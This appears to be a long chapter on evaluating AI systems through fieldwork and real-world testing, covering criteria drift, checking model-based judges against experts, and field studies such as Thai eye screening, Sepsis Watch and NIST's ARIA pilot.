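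Next, the developers built a chatbot that played a lecturer with a teaching problem. Eighteen experts typed advice to it in their own time, for hourly pay, and produced more than 130 dialogues. Some found this tiring because the problems were repetitive, and one could do only two or three dialogues at a sitting. The team decided that these were too few for training and generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them. The team had no time to check the synthetic dialogues directly, so it looked only at the output of the chatbot trained on them.

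Each decision solved a practical problem but took the project further from real consultations. Consultants told the researcher that lecturers sometimes come to them in a vulnerable position and need to talk without putting their careers at risk, a concern that an invented lecturer doesn't have. An observer with a notebook might have disturbed the consultations less than a recording, though some lecturers would probably have refused that too. The researcher could also have gone through the latest consultation afterwards with the consultant, as Beyer and Holtzblatt do with completed events, leaving out anything that identified the lecturer.

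The developers also drafted criteria from online advice about good teaching consultations but found them too generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts edited the draft, compared the chatbot's answers with scores from a model-based judge, and then tried the chatbot themselves.

Many of the experts were unsure what they were supposed to evaluate. The chatbot advised lecturers, the judge scored the chatbot, and the experts' job was to improve the judge's criteria, but they kept thinking about how they wanted the chatbot to behave. "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing," one said. Another wanted to change a criterion and immediately see how the score changed, but the team had no way to do this during the workshop. The experts noticed that the judge disagreed with them, yet they made only small changes to the criteria's wording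 and scales.

The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, but the experts had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, and justify each rating, which quickly proved too tedious. The developers took over because they thought the workshops had taught them how an expert would rate, although one of them had told the researcher that they were not experts in this field. They also used the judge for scoring and adjusted its instructions until its rankings came closer to the manual ones. Its scores could still change when they added to the instructions.

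By the end, people who had never given a teaching consultation were interpreting criteria that experts had edited in 90 minutes. Szymanski and colleagues show how a project can gradually stop consulting experts it values. Their study covered one team at one university and did not examine the chatbot in use, so they do not know whether its advice was worse as a result.

### Criteria that every model passes

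The team used the judge's scores to compare its chatbot with a standard GPT model. The technical lead said that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, "maybe that criterion is not important". In that case, the team tried another criterion that might show a difference between the models.

Removing a criterion on which two models both get full marks makes sense in a comparison, because the difference between their totals stays the same. But fitness for use depends on every requirement, so removing a criterion can make an unfit model look fit.

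Suppose the hospital finds that neither of its two models ever invents a blood test, and drops that check. If the provider updates the chosen model a few months later and the new version sometimes invents one, the hospital's evaluation would not detect it, even though a false test result could harm a patient. A criterion that every model fails is also useless for ranking them, but that failure may be the most important result, because it means the hospital should not use any of them.

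A perfect score can also come from easy test cases or a lenient judge. Before setting a criterion aside, a team could plant a few bad outputs to see whether the judge marks them down. It could then keep two lists, a short one for comparing candidates and a complete one that a model has to pass before each release. Software developers similarly keep running regression tests after a program passes, so that they will notice if it stops working.

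### Criteria drift

Experts in both studies changed their criteria after they saw outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this "criteria drift". They built EvalGen, a program that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark outputs as good or bad, and picks automatic checks that agree with those marks. Nine people who built products with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them.

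Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output in which the model had picked out an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." This participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag and sometimes turned it into an ordinary name, and had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike".

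Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would have stopped the drift, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they find common errors, and to courts, which never finish interpreting a standard.

The study was small, and the setting probably made criteria drift more likely. The tweets were an exercise, so no one needed the results, and nothing outside the outputs could settle whether "Nike" was acceptable. Someone who needed the names to count complaints about companies would have had a reason to accept or reject it.

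Later studies also find that people's judgements of outputs are unstable, but not always for the same reason. The human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) merged several criteria into a few intuitive judgements, relied on surface features such as length and the number of references, and continued to disagree over successive rounds. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared both times, which the researchers did not know in advance. Their two ratings of its overall quality agreed only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's rating would have had to change by about 4.4 points to be convincing evidence that their opinion had changed.

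Yet the researchers hardly changed how much weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance. Much of what Zhang and colleagues call drift may therefore be stable standards applied inconsistently, whereas Shankar's participants changed the standards themselves. A team can reduce inconsistency by having several people rate each output, but when the standards change, it has to decide what the criterion should be.

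Both problems can mislead a team that tunes a system to one round of ratings. Zhang and colleagues adjusted a model-based evaluator to match the first-round ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second round. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for how ratings of the repeated idea had changed.

### Learning about the work or adapting to the model

Setting requirements in advance can still be useful even if criteria change whenever people see outputs, because fieldwork relies on the same kind of learning. The woman who could not describe her monthly report remembered its parts once she had last month's report in front of her, and air traffic controllers found major faults in the electronic flight strips only when they tried the prototype. An output can also remind people of something they know but have never needed to say.

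Suppose a nurse reads a model's note that lists a pending blood test at the top, as the criterion requires, but gives only the laboratory's code. She does not recognise the code and says the note must use the test's ordinary name. Reading the note made her notice a requirement that was always part of her work. Now suppose that, after reading 50 notes that each leave something out, she decides that listing most of the pending tests is enough. She has relaxed the criterion because she has become used to the model, although nothing about the patients has changed.

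A useful check on a change is to ask why it was made and whether that reason would still apply if another model had written the output. The reason for using ordinary names would still apply, because it concerns what nurses can read, but the reason for accepting "most" would not. The change from "every" to "most" proper nouns in Shankar's study is harder to classify, because the exercise had no user whose needs could settle it.

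The hospital can therefore write its requirements and their reasons before anyone sees an output, then let nurses grade a trial set and propose changes. It should record the reason for each change and regrade the earlier notes under the new wording. Then it should finalize the criteria and pass marks and test the model on new cases, because people may have shaped the criteria, even unintentionally, to fit the notes they had already read. If the hospital changed a criterion after reading its 300 notes, finding no omissions in those same notes would no longer support a claim that the omission rate is at most 1%.

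### Checking a model-based judge against experts

Experts cannot read every output, so teams often let a model-based judge apply the criteria. To check the judge, the team has it grade a sample of outputs that experts have also graded, then compares the grades for each criterion. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of 45 questions for people who use such judges, recommends a pilot with both random and difficult cases. The questions also cover whether the team changed its criteria while tuning the judge and how it decided when to stop. The paper recommends repeating the checks in each new setting, because a judge that works well for news summaries may not work for medical notes.

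The share of verdicts on which the judge and the experts agree can be misleading. If 12 of 300 notes are bad, a judge that passes every note agrees with the nurses 96% of the time but catches nothing. Shankar and colleagues instead use two numbers:

- Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject.
- The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that the checks reject.

In one test of EvalGen, a model extracted information from doctors' conversations with patients. The checks that EvalGen selected, some written in code and some using a model, caught only a third of the bad outputs and rejected 10% of the good ones. For product descriptions, the checks caught 73% of the bad outputs but also rejected 39% of the good ones. Those checks used models from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges, but evaluating any set of checks still requires measuring both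 how many bad outputs it catches and how many good ones it rejects.

They also show whether a judge is accurate enough for a pass mark. If b is the true share of bad outputs, c the coverage and f the false failure rate, the judge will on average reject this share of all outputs:

r = c × b + f × (1 − b)

Suppose a judge checks 300 notes for whether they tell the next nurse clearly what to do. It catches 90% of bad notes (its coverage) and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones (its false failure rate). If the model writes no bad notes, the judge will still reject about 15. If 1% of the notes are bad, it will reject about 18. Chance could easily produce a difference of three, so the number of rejections alone cannot show whether the model meets a pass mark of 1% bad notes. A nurse would have to read the rejected notes, which is far less work than reading all 300. The nurse would also have to read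 a random sample of the accepted notes to find out what the judge misses.

Teams should measure coverage and false failures on outputs they did not use to tune the judge. The chatbot developers adjusted their judge until it agreed more closely with manual ratings, so its agreement on those conversations would probably overstate how well it handles new ones.

Some teams take reassurance from agreement among several model judges, which can rise without the judges agreeing detectably more with experts. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five judges from three providers. They had a language model clarify the parts of the scoring instructions on which the judges disagreed most, without using any human ratings. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with expert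 ratings did not detectably change. On medical conversations and general dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns that agreement among model judges does not validate them, because they may share a preference, such as for fluency over accuracy.

An AI judge may also ignore the criterion it is given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept medical conversations and answers the same but reversed the meaning of each criterion, so a judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict. The judge did so in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and although the researchers checked them, some may have been unclear. A deployer could repeat the test with its own criteria at little expense.

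Judges can change after a team has checked them, since providers update their models. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of outputs with human grades and having the judge score them again from time to time. Because the outputs and human grades stay the same, a change in the judge's scores means the judge has changed. The repeated idea in Zhang's study served the same purpose for human raters.

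Ordinary code can check some criteria without a judge. Shankar's participants generally preferred it for counting words or checking a format, because they could read the code and see what it did.

### Why results often lead to no action

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Seventeen had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap.

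Most of the practitioners relied on people's judgement. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts, and 12 began with "vibe checks", or informal trials of the system. Thirteen tried automated tests, but only three used model-based judges. Vibe checks could be quite methodical. One designer of a writing assistant read characters' lines aloud, asked whether they sounded like real people, and recorded marks out of ten in a large spreadsheet.

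Van der Maden and colleagues argue that these informal methods are a necessary response to unpredictable models and that researchers should help teams make them more systematic. That seems right for finding problems, because a designer may notice something that no metric measures. But the designer's impression depends on tacit knowledge that may differ from the user's, and the team behind the migraine program was also confident about what patients wanted to know.

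The practitioners gave two main reasons for the gap. Some results were too vague. A young Black woman who tested one team's chatbot found it patronising, which the team had not noticed. The team accepted her criticism but did not know whether to change the chatbot's persona, the length of its answers or something else. Other results were specific but had too many possible causes. A low score might come from the model, its instructions, the search system that found documents for it, or a combination of these.

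Contextual inquiry is one way to deal with the vague results. A researcher could sit with the woman who found the chatbot patronising, go through her conversation with it, and ask where she first felt that way. One practitioner similarly wanted an evaluation to identify the specific moment when the experience was poor and what made it so.

In another case, the difficulty was that a company had an indicator but no pass mark. A practitioner asked what her company would do if its product scored 0.5 on groundedness, the degree to which its answers are supported by the documents it was given. The best answer she got was that the team would watch for trends. When she asked whether the company would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody replied. A deployer can reject a model without knowing why it failed, but someone has to agree beforehand that a failure means rejection.

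Van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning the evaluation from the start, recording what the team learns from failures, and changing one part of the system at a time. One team used a safety engineering method that starts with a list of outcomes to avoid. The team turned these into requirements and linked each test to one, so a failed test showed which requirement the product did not meet. The recommendations are based on what practitioners said had worked for them, and the study did not test the recommendations or observe the teams at work.

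### Whose requirements count

People can also disagree about what a product should do. One practitioner who worked on legal documents said that his employer cared most about avoiding invented facts, while the vendor and the users might care about other things, and the engineers about technical settings. The company that measured groundedness chose it after designers, product managers and engineers realised in a meeting that they were talking about different things. Groundedness was the option they objected to least, and colleagues had said that relevance was too hard to measure. A response can be fully supported by a document without answering the question, so the compromise could leave out what the customer needed most.

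More evidence can settle some disagreements. If a dietitian's answer and a model's answer differ in whether they use the term "glycaemic index", a researcher can show both versions to patients and ask what they would eat. In other cases, the product can satisfy both sides, for example by giving a student one hint and offering the next step on request. In one test, a user was delighted by behaviour that the engineers considered a bug. The engineers could resolve this disagreement by finding out whether the behaviour caused trouble for anyone else.

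Averages can hide the disagreements that remain. If 90% of users rate a chatbot 9 out of 10 and the other 10% rate it 3, the average is 8.4, which looks good. But if the users who rated it 3 find it patronising and stop asking for help, the chatbot is not fit for them. Evaluators should therefore look at each group's results and test enough people from small groups.

The hardest conflicts are between people with different interests. A hospital manager may want shorter handovers, nurses may want time to check the notes, and patients bear the harm if a test is missed. Experts have interests too. One of the teaching consultants said she was giving the chatbot all her "tips and tricks" even though it was trying to take her job. She had reason to ask how the university would use her knowledge, and another expert in her position might have held some of it back. The workshops included consultants,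 researchers and professors, but not students, though the advice would affect how they were taught.

Fieldwork can bring in the experience of people who are not at the meeting, but it cannot establish how much their needs should count. Chehbouni and colleagues ask teams to state whose values their criteria contain, which at least lets others object. For safety requirements, there is a good case for also letting those who would suffer from a failure, or their representatives, help set the minimum. The manager could then choose the fastest model that meets it. Patients may still disagree with one another or ask for something that no model can do. The hospital then has to decide, and it should record who decided, whose requirement they set aside and why.

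## Observing the model in real use

The hospital set its requirements by watching nurses write their own handover notes. Those requirements may go out of date once a model changes how the nurses work, so fieldwork has to continue after the model is in use.

### How a tool changes the work around it

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, saw such a change at an American technology company with about 200 employees. Their Harvard Business Review article, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), reports on eight months of research in 2025. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. The researchers observed the work in person two days a week, followed internal communication channels and held more than 40 interviews.

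Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day. Some sent prompts during lunch or just before leaving their desks. Product managers and designers began to write code with AI, so engineers spent more time reviewing and correcting their colleagues' code. Engineers often did this informally, in chat threads or at someone's desk, so a count of formal code reviews would have left it out.

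A fieldworker who visited before the tools arrived would have had little reason to write a requirement about designers' code. Later, the company might have needed one, such as a requirement that designers can tell which parts an engineer has to check. It might also have needed to measure time saved differently. If a designer saves three hours by not waiting for an engineer, but the engineer spends two hours correcting the code, the company has saved one hour.

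The answers also depend on when a researcher asks. In an interview with Laura Counts, Ye said that people talked about momentum and new abilities when describing moments of prompting. When they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier and less able to disconnect. Asking people how satisfied they are after every AI answer would therefore probably give more favourable results than talking to them at the end of the week. The research is still in progress and covers one company without a comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the extra work AI caused.

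### What to study before and after the model arrives

Fieldwork before a model arrives can find existing conditions, such as a slow internet connection or an unwritten check. It also gives the hospital a baseline, which is hard to reconstruct once nurses stop writing notes themselves. But people can only guess at that stage how they will react to the model. The hospital has to watch them use it to learn whether they still go through the laboratory's list, what they do when they disagree with a note, and which other jobs they start giving the model.

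Some of the clearest examples come from older, single-purpose AI systems. Researchers who studied these systems in use found requirements that accuracy tests had not covered. Some of these requirements would have been easy to find earlier.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Nurses in Thai clinics photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to an eye specialist, often in batches covering several weeks. The specialist typically replied one to two weeks later. Google had developed a system that could assess a photograph on the spot. An earlier accuracy study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), tested such an algorithm on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All were gradable, meaning clear enough to assess.

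In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when nurses used the system. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics, observing eye screenings and interviewing the nurses. A separate study measured the system's accuracy at the same time.

To avoid mistakes, the system rejected poor-quality images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow uploads also caused delays. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that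 the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

The accuracy test had not checked whether the system could give a usable answer before the patient went home, using photographs taken in these clinics. If a system rejects 21% of images and is correct on 95% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for only about 75% of all images (0.79 × 0.95).

Google could have found most of this beforehand. A researcher could have spent a morning in a few clinics, tried uploading some images, and run the system on every photograph the nurses took, including the bad ones. Other findings required having the system in the clinics. Doctors dismissed some nurses' assessments ("They don't believe us," one nurse said), and these nurses hoped to use the system's results to convince them.

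The team responded by changing the procedure. Eye specialists began reviewing ungradable images together with the patient's records, so patients no longer automatically had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The model could stay the same because the requirement applied to the whole screening service.

The system was also accurate in real clinics. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020, reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. It also reports that 31.5% of patients received a referral, but this figure combines referrals for eye disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. A hospital would have to count separately how many people had to travel because of a bad photograph.

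### Child welfare, sepsis and radiology

Since 2016, child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used an algorithm to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. It combines hundreds of pieces of administrative data into one risk score, as *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes. The score estimates the likelihood of harmful outcomes in the months after the report, while workers tend to focus on whether the child is safe now. The designers intended the score to complement that focus.

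Kawakami and colleagues (2022) used interviews and contextual inquiry to study how workers made these decisions. According to a summary in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), workers had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool and were unsure how to combine its long-term predictions with their own judgement of immediate safety. Even when the score is accurate, a worker needs to know what it predicts and when to give it less weight. The county could have found much of this confusion before the launch by giving workers scores for completed cases and asking them to explain their decisions.

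At Duke University Hospital, a system called Sepsis Watch identifies emergency patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied its introduction for *Repairing Innovation* (2020). Nurses outside the emergency department monitored the risk scores and phoned the doctors responsible for high-risk patients. These calls went against the usual hierarchy because a nurse who had not seen the patient was raising a possible diagnosis with a doctor. The nurses learned to read the patient's record first, call at a suitable moment and choose their words carefully.

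An accuracy test measures whether the system's score is correct, but the patient benefits only if the doctor acts on it. Earlier fieldwork could have shown how nurses and doctors dealt with each other, but not fully how to make these calls, because the nurses developed that skill while using the system.

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a large American hospital who were evaluating five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them. The accuracy tests had compared each tool's answers with labels from qualified experts, which did not capture the know-how experts use in uncertain cases. The evaluation should also have required labels good enough to stand in for a real diagnosis. The managers could have checked this before a trial by asking how the experts produced the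 labels and watching radiologists work through difficult cases.

In 2022, the same three researchers published a comparison of three radiology departments that used AI. In all three, the AI sometimes disagreed with the radiologists without giving a reason, leaving them to resolve the disagreement. Only one department consistently took the AI's results into account in its final diagnoses. Its radiologists had developed ways of questioning a result and relating it to their own reasoning. The hospital could have predicted these disagreements, but it could learn which departments would find a way to deal with them only by seeing the tools in use.

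### Language models at work

Field evidence about language models is still limited. In health care, Science News' *Open wide and say AI, + H2O from fog and more* describes a review of evaluations which found that only 5% used real patient data and few covered real tasks such as summarising a patient's visit. Szymanski and colleagues' 12-week ethnography followed the team that built a teaching chatbot rather than the lecturers who would use it.

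Workers may also have reasons to hide what they do. *Configuration Work* (2025) reports that several people whose employers discouraged some uses of language models described a climate of self-censorship in which colleagues underreported their use. A fieldworker who asks at the office may therefore hear only about approved uses and miss the riskier ones on workers' private phones.

The researchers' solution was a studio outside the workplace, where people could reproduce parts of their work and talk openly about the model. This makes honest answers more likely but removes the interruptions, colleagues and deadlines that affect how people use a model. A fieldworker could use the studio to learn which practices exist, then ask permission to watch some of them in the office, promising not to identify anyone to management.

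Ye and Ranganathan's study shows how language models changed a workplace, but not whether a benchmark would have predicted the change. Answering that requires a test score and a field result for the same use. A deployer that already has both could check whether its test predicted the field result.

### Checking a cheap test against what happens in use

Liao and Xiao want evaluators to develop tests "from the downstream up". Researchers would first study people using a model for a real task to find out what those people need from it. They would then design cheaper tests, such as ratings or automatic scores, to estimate how well the model meets those needs, and check the results against data from the field. There are precedents in computer interface design, where researchers have built simulated users and compared them with real ones, and in education, where researchers judge some exams by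 how well they predict later success.

The invented hospital already has a cheap test, which checks whether every pending blood test appears in the top five lines of a note. To validate it, the hospital needs to know whether passing the test makes the incoming nurse more likely to learn about the pending tests. Observing only Model B's notes would not answer this, because nearly all of them pass. The hospital could instead run a simulation in which nurses prepare for a shift with 200 notes about past patients, half of which pass the check. Afterwards, a researcher asks each nurse which results are still pending. The results might look like this:

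| Result of the cheap test | Nurse knows every pending test | Nurse misses at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Note passes | 92 | 8 |
| Note fails | 40 | 60 |

Nurses miss something after 60% of the failing notes but only 8% of the passing ones, so the test is clearly measuring something useful, and a model that often fails it is unlikely to suit the ward. But even if a model always passes, a nurse might still be unaware of a pending test in 8% of handovers, or about 16 times a week if the ward produces 200 such notes weekly. Because the 8% comes from only 100 passing notes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 15%.

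The researcher would then look at those eight cases. If most of the notes listed four or more tests and the nurses had read only the first two, the hospital could require the most urgent tests to come first. It would have to try the new rule on fresh notes. It should also observe some real handovers, because nurses in a simulation are interrupted less and know that someone will question them. In a real handover, an observer who sees a nurse miss an urgent test has to speak up, even if that spoils the measurement.

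Another way to validate a cheap test is to check whether it ranks models in the same order as field results. This requires several models in real use, because a test that ranked models at random would get the order exactly right one time in six with three models, but only one time in 120 with five. Few deployers could run five models on their wards, so they would have to share results.

A validated test also needs rechecking when the work changes. In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw a similar lesson from safety testing in transport, aerospace and medicine. They argue that metrics should apply to real-world performance and that evaluators should keep refining them.

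### A cycle of real-world evaluation

The position paper *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes making such studies a regular part of AI evaluation. It distinguishes a system's immediate outputs from its second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using it. Evaluators would first establish what matters in a particular setting. They would then have people deliberately try to make the system fail (red teaming) to find out which failures are possible, and have people use it normally (field testing) to see how often those failures happen.

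The paper proposes field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system in several sessions over days or weeks. Researchers would randomise parts of the test and record both what people do and what the system produces. The paper suggests shared testing centres for this costly work.

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into a six-stage cycle. Its example is a hypothetical school worried about teachers and students relying too much on a chatbot.

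| Stage | Main task | At the school |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Find out what people care about and write the Context Brief | Define over-reliance as deferring to the chatbot instead of using one's own judgement |
| Identify | Decide what evidence is needed | Plan classroom activities in which deference would be visible |
| Represent | Run the tests with varied participants | Recruit teachers from different schools, with different experience of AI |
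| Compare | Connect the results to the original concern | Count how often teachers review quizzes written by AI |
| Learn | Help people outside the technical team use the findings | Discuss the results with teachers in plain language |
| Extend | Monitor the system and update the evaluation | Watch for changes in learning, teaching and reliance on the chatbot |

The last stage leads back to the first, so if teachers started using the chatbot to mark essays as well as write quizzes, the school would reconsider what it needs to measure. This makes the cycle better suited to a changing workplace than a single test before purchase. However, *CIRCLE* does not report a trial of the whole cycle, and Holmes and colleagues leave testing the Context Brief in real deployments to future work.

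In *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, Briggs, Westling and Skeadas describe one activity in the school's field test, in which a student takes a grammar quiz that the AI marks. Evaluators look for correct answers that the AI marks wrong and see whether the student questions the marking. Briggs and colleagues also want evaluators to record workarounds outside the chatbot, such as students turning to another tool.

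However, they suggest spending only 10 to 15 minutes on each activity, which students could do remotely. A student who questions a wrong mark during a short test may stop checking after three months of mostly correct marks. A researcher would have to return to the same classroom during the year to see whether this happens.

The cost may be too high for one school. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes plans for a shared testing environment in which large remote panels would try commercial systems and report how they used, adapted or abandoned them. A companion service would turn the results into indicators that organisations could compare. Remote panels would reach many more people than a fieldworker can, but they would not show what happens at a particular desk. A school could use the results to choose what to look for on its own visits.

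### NIST's ARIA pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot of the ARIA programme, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications helped people learn about a television series without spoilers, plan a meal or plan a trip. These harmless tasks stood in for riskier ones. Spoilers, for instance, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

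NIST tested applications with fixed prompts, with red teamers and with field testers who chose their own questions. Annotators assessed the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. The table shows some of NIST's (2025) example scores for three applications. The maximum score is 10, and higher scores mean more risk that the application is not valid and reliable.

| Application | Fixed prompts, scored by annotators | Field tests, scored by annotators | Field tests, scored from testers' answers |
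|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because they did different tasks, but each application's scores can be compared across tests. Fixed prompts indicated less risk than field testing did for the trip planner and television guide, but more for the meal planner.

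One reason may be that NIST used only three fixed prompts for the television guide, five for the trip planner and eight for the meal planner. All eight meal prompts concerned hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one asked for them "the more raw, the better". Such a request can expose a dangerous answer, but it is a poor guide to what happens when most people plan dinner. The pilot therefore shows that a small set of prompts can mislead in either direction, but not how well a larger set based on fieldwork would predict use.

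The annotators and testers also disagreed. For the meal planner, testers' answers indicated less risk than the annotators' assessments did. Testers may have overlooked conflicts with their dietary needs, or the annotators may have objected to things that did not matter to the testers. To find out, someone would have to sit down with the testers and review their conversations. The annotators also found the conversations hard to judge. Before a step to make their judgements more consistent, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 decisions about whether an application had broken a rule.

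Each of the three applications gets an overall score equal to the worst of its results from fixed prompts, red teaming and field testing. This prevents a good result in one test from hiding a bad result in another. Within field testing, however, NIST averaged the annotators' and testers' scores, so the meal planner received 2.80 even though the annotators gave it 3.56.

NIST says ARIA's field tests take place in "pseudo-real world conditions". The testers followed instructions such as "Suppose you want to plan a meal". They said how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but nobody checked whether they did. A field study in people's kitchens could find problems these tests would not, such as a recipe that takes two hours when the cook has 30 minutes.

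ARIA does not certify products, as GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning such evaluations. The manual could help a deployer replace the pilot's scenarios with its own.

### People who know that someone is watching

A nurse may read a model's note more carefully when a researcher is standing beside her, so observation can make a model look safer than it is. The hospital has good reason to worry if nurses miss errors even while being watched, but nurses who catch every error then may still miss some when no one is watching. Longer visits help because people get used to the observer, and planted errors can show whether nurses keep checking.

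Privacy limits what researchers can record. A handover note contains information about patients, who may not know about the study, and a record of every correction could let managers judge individual nurses. Schwartz and colleagues want monitoring to collect no more data than it needs, use the data only for a stated purpose and avoid constant surveillance of individuals. The hospital could report errors by ward instead of by nurse and keep the fieldworker's notes from managers. This would make individual mistakes harder to investigate, but nurses who feared punishment might hide their mistakes anyway.

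### Few sites and changing models

Results from a few sites may not apply elsewhere. In a study of retinal screening reported by the medical news site MDedge, 42.5% of photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. A trained photographer took the pictures in the specialty clinics, while medical assistants took them in primary care. A team that visited only specialty clinics would have greatly underestimated how many photographs were ungradable.

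Collecting more cases at the same sites helps less than it seems, because cases from one clinic tend to resemble each other. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases per site, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between sites. Suppose researchers collect 100 photographs at each of 11 clinics, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 10.9, so the 1,100 photographs provide about as much information about clinics in general as 101 independent ones. Ten photographs from each of 110 clinics would provide about as much information as 579 independent ones. Such brief visits would reveal little about how nurses work, so a team might study a few clinics closely and then collect a small number of photographs from many others.

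Models can also change during a study. If a provider updates the hospital's model in the third month of a six-month study, the average error rate may not be accurate for either version. The hospital should record which version wrote each note and ask the provider to keep the old one available until the study ends. If the provider can't, the hospital can analyse the periods before and after the update separately and run the same past cases through both versions. If the notes differ in a way that could affect nurses, the fieldworker should observe that kind of handover again.

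Field studies can also be out of date by the time they are published. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) draws on interviews with people in small Kenyan and Nigerian businesses between July and October 2023. The paper warns that the tools, prices and typical failures have changed since then, and that readers should not treat the results as an assessment of current models. A deployer can still use an old field study to decide what to look for, but must measure error rates again with the model it plans to use.

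## General-purpose models whose uses cannot be listed in advance

All the fieldwork described so far started from a known use. The hospital wanted handover notes, so it could send someone to observe a ward. The model's provider has no such starting point, because it sells the same model to law firms, schools and people planning birthday parties. The requirement that every pending blood test appear in the first five lines applies only to handover notes, and nobody would discover it by studying the model alone.

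*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model is harder to evaluate when it has no fixed task. Developers of a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, for example, train it on past loans with known outcomes and keep some of those loans for testing. This gives evaluators a clear target, a limited range of inputs and reproducible results. A language model learns mainly by predicting words in a huge quantity of text, but people buy it for other uses. Evaluators therefore test broad capabilities such as reasoning, and Wang and colleagues consider the link between these and any particular job often quite tenuous. Deployers also adapt models with their own instructions or further training, so the same model can behave very differently on what looks like the same task.

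People already put computers and medicines to uses their makers never intended. But Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers often design generative AI to be open-ended.

### The cost of studying every use

Suppose a provider counts 20 common uses of its model, such as summarising records and answering customers, and finds each of them in 10 kinds of workplace. Two weeks of fieldwork on each of the 200 combinations would take one fieldworker 400 weeks, or almost eight years, and many of the uses would have changed by then.

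If the provider sorts the 200 combinations into 15 clusters and studies one member of each, the fieldwork takes 30 weeks, but nobody visits the other 185 combinations. If one in five of those has an important requirement that the studied member of its cluster lacks, the provider will miss important requirements in 37 combinations. To check whether each cluster's requirements apply to its other members, the provider could spend half a day on each of the 185, long enough for one contextual inquiry session. This would add about 18 working weeks, bringing the total to 48 or 49, about an eighth of the original 400.

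These savings depend on the clusters being sound. Liao and Xiao define a use case loosely, as a useful level of abstraction for a cluster of applications, and leave open how to find that level. They suggest asking whether use cases differ enough in their requirements and are few enough to test. Similar requirements within each cluster are equally important. A fieldworker who has studied one application in a cluster can check for this by asking whether the reasons for its requirements also apply to the others.

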